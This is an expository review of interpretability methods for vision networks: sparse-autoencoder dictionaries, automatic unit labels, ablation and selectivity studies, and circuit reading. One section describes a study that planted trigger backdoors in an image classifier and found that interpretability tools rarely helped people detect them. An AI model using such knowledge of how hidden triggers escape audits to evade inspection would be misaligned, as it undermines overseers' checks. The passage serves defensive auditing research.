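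K-means may have an unfair advantage here. It groups images whose activity is similar across the whole layer, so images near the centre of a cluster are likely to look alike. A unit's top images only need to strongly activate that one unit. Klindt and colleagues also tried adding the activity of two units. Most of the sums were less interpretable than the better of the two units, but a good fraction were more interpretable. New directions are therefore not automatically clearer than units, and it matters how they are chosen.

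### A different seed, a different dictionary

If a dictionary contains the network's real features, a second search should find the same ones. Fel and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the elements of two dictionaries to match as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1. For one common type of autoencoder on the vision transformer DINOv2, the score was about 0.5.

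They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the elements survive a change of seed and half are new. An average of 0.5 would also result if every element had a partner 60 degrees away, in which case the whole dictionary would have shifted, without half of it being lost. Either way, a researcher who names an element in one run may not find it in another. In one example, the second most important element for recognising rabbits had no close counterpart in another run.

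Older methods such as NMF were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Colin and colleagues chose NMF for their study partly because of its stability. Fel and colleagues' remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each element to be a weighted average of real activations. It was about as stable as the older methods, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders. However, a stable method can make the same mistake every time, so stability does not prove that its results are correct.

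The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that wider autoencoders tend to score better on reconstruction and interpretability, but lists three problems with scale: a feature may split into several narrower ones, a narrow feature may absorb some of the cases a general one should cover, and separate features may merge. Gorton's two boundary detectors show why splitting is hard to judge. Fur may be a real distinction for the network, or a larger dictionary might go on to separate short fur from long fur, with no obvious place to stop.

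*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionary size with pairs of synthetic images that differed in only one attribute. A dictionary element that matches an attribute should respond when that attribute changes. In autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries sometimes matched the attributes worse, and moderate sizes gave the best compromise.

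### What a dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs a layer perfectly, and the size of the error is a poor measure of what the dictionary misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

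The difference arises because common features dominate the variance. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while ignoring nearly all the rare features. Photographs probably also contain many rare features, so the same could happen in a convolutional network.

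Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and interpretability in vision transformers. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, and the autoencoders explained between 89% and 99% of the variance. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each element from captions of small image patches, then use that description to predict how strongly the element would respond to other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This correlation was not closely related to reconstruction quality, or to another score intended to measure whether elements have a single meaning.

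Low scores in this test don't prove that the elements are garbled, because a caption may omit the detail that activates an element. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method with 16 people, but on only two elements. Over 14 images, human and machine scores correlated at 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Their results give more reason to doubt the automatic scores than dictionaries in general.

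### Would an untrained network pass the same tests?

Clear directions might also come from the images and have little to do with what the network has learned. Photographs of the sea are blue, and even random filters respond consistently to blue. An untrained network with the same architecture is a good control, because it receives the same images but has learned nothing.

For language models, the result is discouraging. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models with ones trained on copies with random weights. In many cases, automatic interpretability scores were similar for both, especially in the largest models. But the random models' features tended to be simpler, responding to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while features in the later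 layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The scores were not necessarily wrong, since a simple feature can be perfectly interpretable, but they did not measure learning.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoder in a similar way. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept its elements close to random starting directions, and trained the rest on a language model's activations. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. Elements kept close to their starting directions still had room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. But a score that hardly changes when researchers fix part of the dictionary at random can't confirm that the dictionary is right.

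Klindt and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for a convolutional network, repeating their comparison on an untrained ResNet50. K-means clusters were already more interpretable than units, so the difference between clusters and units can't be due entirely to features that training put into superposition. Before training, though, colour best predicted which images would activate a unit or cluster, while after training the class label was a better predictor.

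Colin and colleagues tested only trained networks in their human study. Given this result, some of the advantage they found for directions might also appear in an untrained ResNet50. Probably not all of it would, since they found clearer directions in deep layers, where matching by colour should be less useful. No published study seems to have tested people on dictionary directions from an untrained convolutional network.

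### How much garbling survives?

The human study gives a rough estimate of how much garbling comes from describing a layer by its units. If people guess whenever they see no pattern and are otherwise always right, half their guesses will be correct. The share of trials without a visible pattern is then twice the error rate.

| Network | No visible pattern, units | No visible pattern, directions | Reduction |
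|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48% | 30% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 46% | 37% | 19% |

By this estimate, a change of basis removes between a fifth and two fifths of the garbling. The assumption behind the estimate is crude, because people make careless mistakes on clear features, which makes the remaining garbling look larger. They can also get some garbled features right by elimination, which makes it look smaller. The test also leaves out moderate activations.

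A better dictionary might remove more, since this one had only ten elements per unit and the researchers tested one of them. But the improvement might be smaller if they tested every element or subtracted any advantage directions have in an untrained network.

Deep layers seem the most likely to benefit, because in those layers people understood directions best and autoencoder features matched better than units between ResNet-50s trained with different seeds. The choice of units may therefore explain the unreadable pictures from the end of GoogLeNet more than those from its middle layers, but nobody has yet repeated the human study on those final layers.

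## What goes wrong when a method assumes clean features?

Even with a better dictionary, some directions in a layer remain garbled, but many methods treat every unit as a detector for one nameable thing. Researchers use these methods to label a network's units, find which ones matter, trace its computations and look for faults. A garbled unit has different consequences in each case.

### Every unit gets a name

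An automatic labelling method gives each unit the name that fits it best, even if the unit responds to nothing a person can identify. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used the image-and-text model CLIP to compare 20,000 common English words with the images that most activate a unit. A word scores well if it fits those images better than it fits the images that most activate other units. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. When choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it correctly named 95% of the output units, whose correct names we know.

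Hidden units were harder to label. Two raters looked at the ten top-activating images for each of 500 random units and judged whether the label matched, scoring 1 for "yes" and 0.5 for "maybe". The average score was 0.655. The method labeled one unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "music", although neither people nor another automatic method could find a clear concept for it. In a larger study, online workers rated their agreement with the labels at 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they also gave randomly chosen words 2.61.

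Oikarinen and Weng suggest ignoring labels with a low matching score, and estimate from this that 20% to 30% of units have no simple explanation. But the cut-off doesn't separate clean units from garbled ones very sharply. They set it so that labels above it had an average rating of 0.75, but labels below it still averaged 0.53.

A longer label can describe a unit that no single word fits. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The method builds labels in steps, keeping the ten best at each one. For one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, "water" had an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" had 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" had 0.16. Across the layer's 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

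Some of this increase is unavoidable, since letting a search add optional concepts can raise its best score on the images it uses and cannot lower it. But the longer labels also corrected mistakes. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", while the longer label listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, so the unit apparently detects sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of these units was labeled "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Of the other 88 units, 28 had labels that looked just as arbitrary, but the images they described had something in common. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, which the dataset had no name for. A person still has to look at the images to tell whether a unit mixes unrelated things or detects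 one thing that the dataset doesn't name.

### Do the labels predict activations?

Most labels describe only a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this leaves out. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the impact Iᵢ on every image i in the ImageNet validation set, which combines the changes in accuracy and loss. The share of the effect that comes from the most activating images is

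share = Σ |Iᵢ| over those images / Σ |Iᵢ| over all images

| Most activating images included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 100 images are only 0.2% of the 50,000, and each has nearly eight times the average effect, but a label based on them leaves out more than 98% of what the unit does. The measure may exaggerate this problem because it adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny changes on images where the unit hardly matters could make up a large share of the total.

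A unit's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One unit in the last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe units with weighted sums of concepts. One begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They test a label by using it to predict the unit's activations on new images. A separate image-and-text model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in an image, and the weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation. Labels from earlier methods predicted activations poorly. When predictions replaced the real activations in the network, the weighted sums scored more than three times as high as the earlier labels.

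The choice of test matters as much as the choice of label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds only to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
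| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Raters who see only activating images, as in the CLIP-Dissect study, can't detect when a label such as "animal" is too general. Testing only images that fit the label misses the opposite error, where a label such as "dog" is too narrow. Researchers checked 18 measures by randomly removing half of a correct label's matches or adding as many false ones, either of which should lower the score. Only five measures passed reliably, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between label and activation.

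Several recent methods test labels on generated images, which has the second of these weaknesses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a test in which a program generates images of each candidate label k and records the unit's average activation, a(k). The score is

φ(k) = (a(k) − min a) / (max a − min a)

where the minimum and maximum are over all candidate labels. Suppose a mixed unit averages 8 on generated cats, 7 on generated cars and 0 on the least exciting label. "Cat" then gets a perfect score of 1, although the unit responds almost as strongly to cars. The score of 0.875 for "car" would reveal the mixture, but only to someone who looked beyond the winning label. *LINE* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly proposes new labels, also scores them on generated images.

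### Do readable units matter to the network?

If a network relies mostly on readable units, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this using class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit favours one class. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in loss. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, and it came mostly from the early layers.

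Morcos and colleagues concluded that research focused on highly selective units might be misleading. They also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. So heavy dependence on single units is not a sign that a network has learned good features.

Zhou and colleagues replied later that year that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. Their examples include the bed detector described earlier and a waterfall detector whose removal cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the conv5 units in their scene-trained AlexNet, removing the unit cut accuracy by over 10% on at least one class. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class.

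With 365 classes, the largest drop would be large partly by chance. But removing random directions from the same layer caused smaller maximum drops, so chance can't explain the whole effect. The result was clearer for groups of units. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. The two studies are compatible, since a unit can be vital to a few classes and still barely affect average accuracy.

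Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Another unit may hold a copy of the same information, or later layers may have come to depend on a unit that training could have done without. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by minimising

classification loss − α · (average class selectivity)

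A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

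The networks might have moved the selectivity into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations in each layer and found that these had also become less selective overall. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, so the penalty may have hidden the selectivity there without removing much of it.

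*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that a penalty suppressing class selectivity in all but the last module of a ResNet-50 harmed accuracy when applied from the start of training, but hardly at all when it began after the first epoch. In the trained network, the last module was the only one where removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

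These experiments don't settle whether *readable* units matter, because class selectivity is a poor measure of readability. Suppose a mixed unit has an activation of 1 on five cat classes and ten car classes and 0 on ImageNet's other 985 classes. Its average activation outside its top class is 14/999, or 0.014, so its selectivity is 0.97. A curve detector that fires about equally on every class has a selectivity near 0, although people understand it far better. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features.

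More direct evidence is limited. Mu and Andreas found that the scene network was more accurate on images that activated its better-explained units, with a correlation of 0.31. This may only mean that images with clear, familiar objects are easier to label and classify. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units that closely matched a concept did more damage to the worst-affected class, but this damage was more strongly related to a unit's class selectivity than to how closely it matched a concept.

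### Reading the weights between named units

Circuit analysis explains a computation by reading the weights between units. For example, Olah and colleagues used it to trace a car detector to units for windows and wheels. This works only if each unit's label describes everything the unit does.

Suppose unit U responds to cats and cars, unit V responds only to cats, and the score for "car" is 2U − 2V. A car activates only U, which adds 2 to the score. A cat activates both units, and their contributions cancel. Someone who labelled U "cat" from the images that activate it most would conclude that cats are evidence for cars. Even if they labelled U correctly, they could mistake the negative weight on V for a rule that cats count against cars, when it only cancels U's response to cats.

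A negative weight can also be meaningful. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode the absence of something, meaning that adding it to the image lowers their activation. A network might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. Top-activating images and ordinary feature visualizations leave out the thing that suppresses the unit. The researchers built a small network by hand to distinguish rightward motion from motion in both directions. Standard methods failed to show that leftward motion suppressed its output, but searching for images that *minimise* the activation before the ReLU did show it.

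As Hesse and colleagues point out, "NOT blue" in a compositional label means only that the unit's active regions and the blue regions seldom overlap in the dataset. The label doesn't establish that blue has any effect on the unit.

CLIP-Dissect roughly tests how well the names of units account for the weights between them. Across all 2 million weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50, the correlation between a weight and the similarity of the two units' names was 0.12. Among the 50,000 largest weights it was 0.26. The relationship is real, but it accounts for only about 1% and 7% of the variation in the weights. Similarity is a crude standard, since "wheel" is good evidence for "car" without meaning the same thing. Still, when Oikarinen and Weng guessed each image's class from the name of the hidden unit that contributed most to the network's prediction, they were right only 10% of the time.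 That is far better than chance, but evidently most decisions can't be explained by a single named unit.

Published circuits usually begin with units that researchers already understand. Hesse and colleagues call the evidence for inhibition in Olah and colleagues' circuits anecdotal and limited to small circuits. Studies that start this way can prove that a clean mechanism exists, which is what *Zoom In* set out to do for curves. They can't show how much of the network works that way unless they also report on the units left out. The similar forced-choice scores of hand-picked and random units don't show this either, because understanding a unit's strongest activations is much easier than explaining all its weights.

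### Can people find a planted fault?

An audit looks for unwanted behaviour that nobody has described in advance, and it assumes that the behaviour will appear as a feature a person can recognise. Nobody knows every fault in an ordinary network, so nobody can say how many an audit missed.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted faults in an ImageNet classifier by training it to give a chosen wrong answer for each of twelve triggers. The triggers were of three kinds: a small patch pasted onto the image, a change in the image's style, and an ordinary object in the scene. People then saw the output of an interpretability tool and tried to pick the trigger from a list.

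Tools that highlight influential pixels often failed even on images that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that synthesise images, which need no examples of the trigger. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. Visualising hidden units connected to the network's wrong answer helped less than visualising the output unit for that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, so pictures of a few units mostly show irrelevant things.

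A 2024 competition invited new methods for the same benchmark. Its entries set a new record, but the organisers concluded that it was still difficult to help people diagnose such faults reliably. The benchmark may also be easier than diagnosing real faults, because a person could recognise and name each planted trigger. A real fault might depend on a pattern with no name, or on the absence of something. Hesse and colleagues report that they found biases that depend on absence, and that accounting for them improved attempts to remove bias from a network.

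### What can partial understanding still achieve?

Defenders of unit-level research reply that an explanation can be tested even if it is incomplete. If a unit detects snow, removing that unit should make the network worse at recognizing snowy places. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes such a test on a VGG-16 trained on scenes, where removing one snow unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9% to 10%.

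They also describe experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off twenty units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on door units added doors only in sensible places, never in the sky. These results are hard to explain if people are merely reading the labels into top-activating images. However, nearly half of the tree pixels may have remained, so the twenty units were not the network's only way to draw trees. The CoinRun edits had the same limitation.

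An intervention confirms the effect that the researcher looked for but doesn't show whether there are other effects. In the earlier example, removing the mixed unit U would lower the score for cars, just as removing a pure car detector would. To notice the difference, a researcher would also have to check cats, because without U, V would lower the car score for a cat to −2.

The other reply is to describe the layer in a different basis. If U and V mix two features, a suitable dictionary can separate them, and circuit analysis can then use the new directions. The clustering results of Klindt and colleagues show that garbled units can still carry readable information. But the labels, interventions and weights for the new directions need the same tests as before, and the choice of dictionary adds uncertainty.

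### Checks before trusting a feature

A user can begin by choosing units at random and reporting how many have no convincing description. This takes little effort and shows whether a striking example is typical. For each unit, the user should also look at images from the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels usually fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%.

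Users should test a label on images that weren't used to choose it, including both images that fit the label and images that don't, and compare the result with that of a random word. They should also check the runner-up labels, since one that scores nearly as well but means something unrelated suggests a mixed unit. Minimising the unit's activation can reveal what suppresses it.

Before claiming that the network uses a feature, the user should write down which classes the network should get worse at without it, then remove it and check performance on every class. Removing random directions provides a baseline. The replacement value also matters, because Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. If nothing changes, the user should try removing similar units together before concluding that the feature is unimportant.

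Features from a dictionary need to be checked against a second run with a new random seed and, where possible, against an untrained network. An audit needs a planted fault of the kind it is supposed to find. If the auditors can't find the planted fault, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the network is safe.
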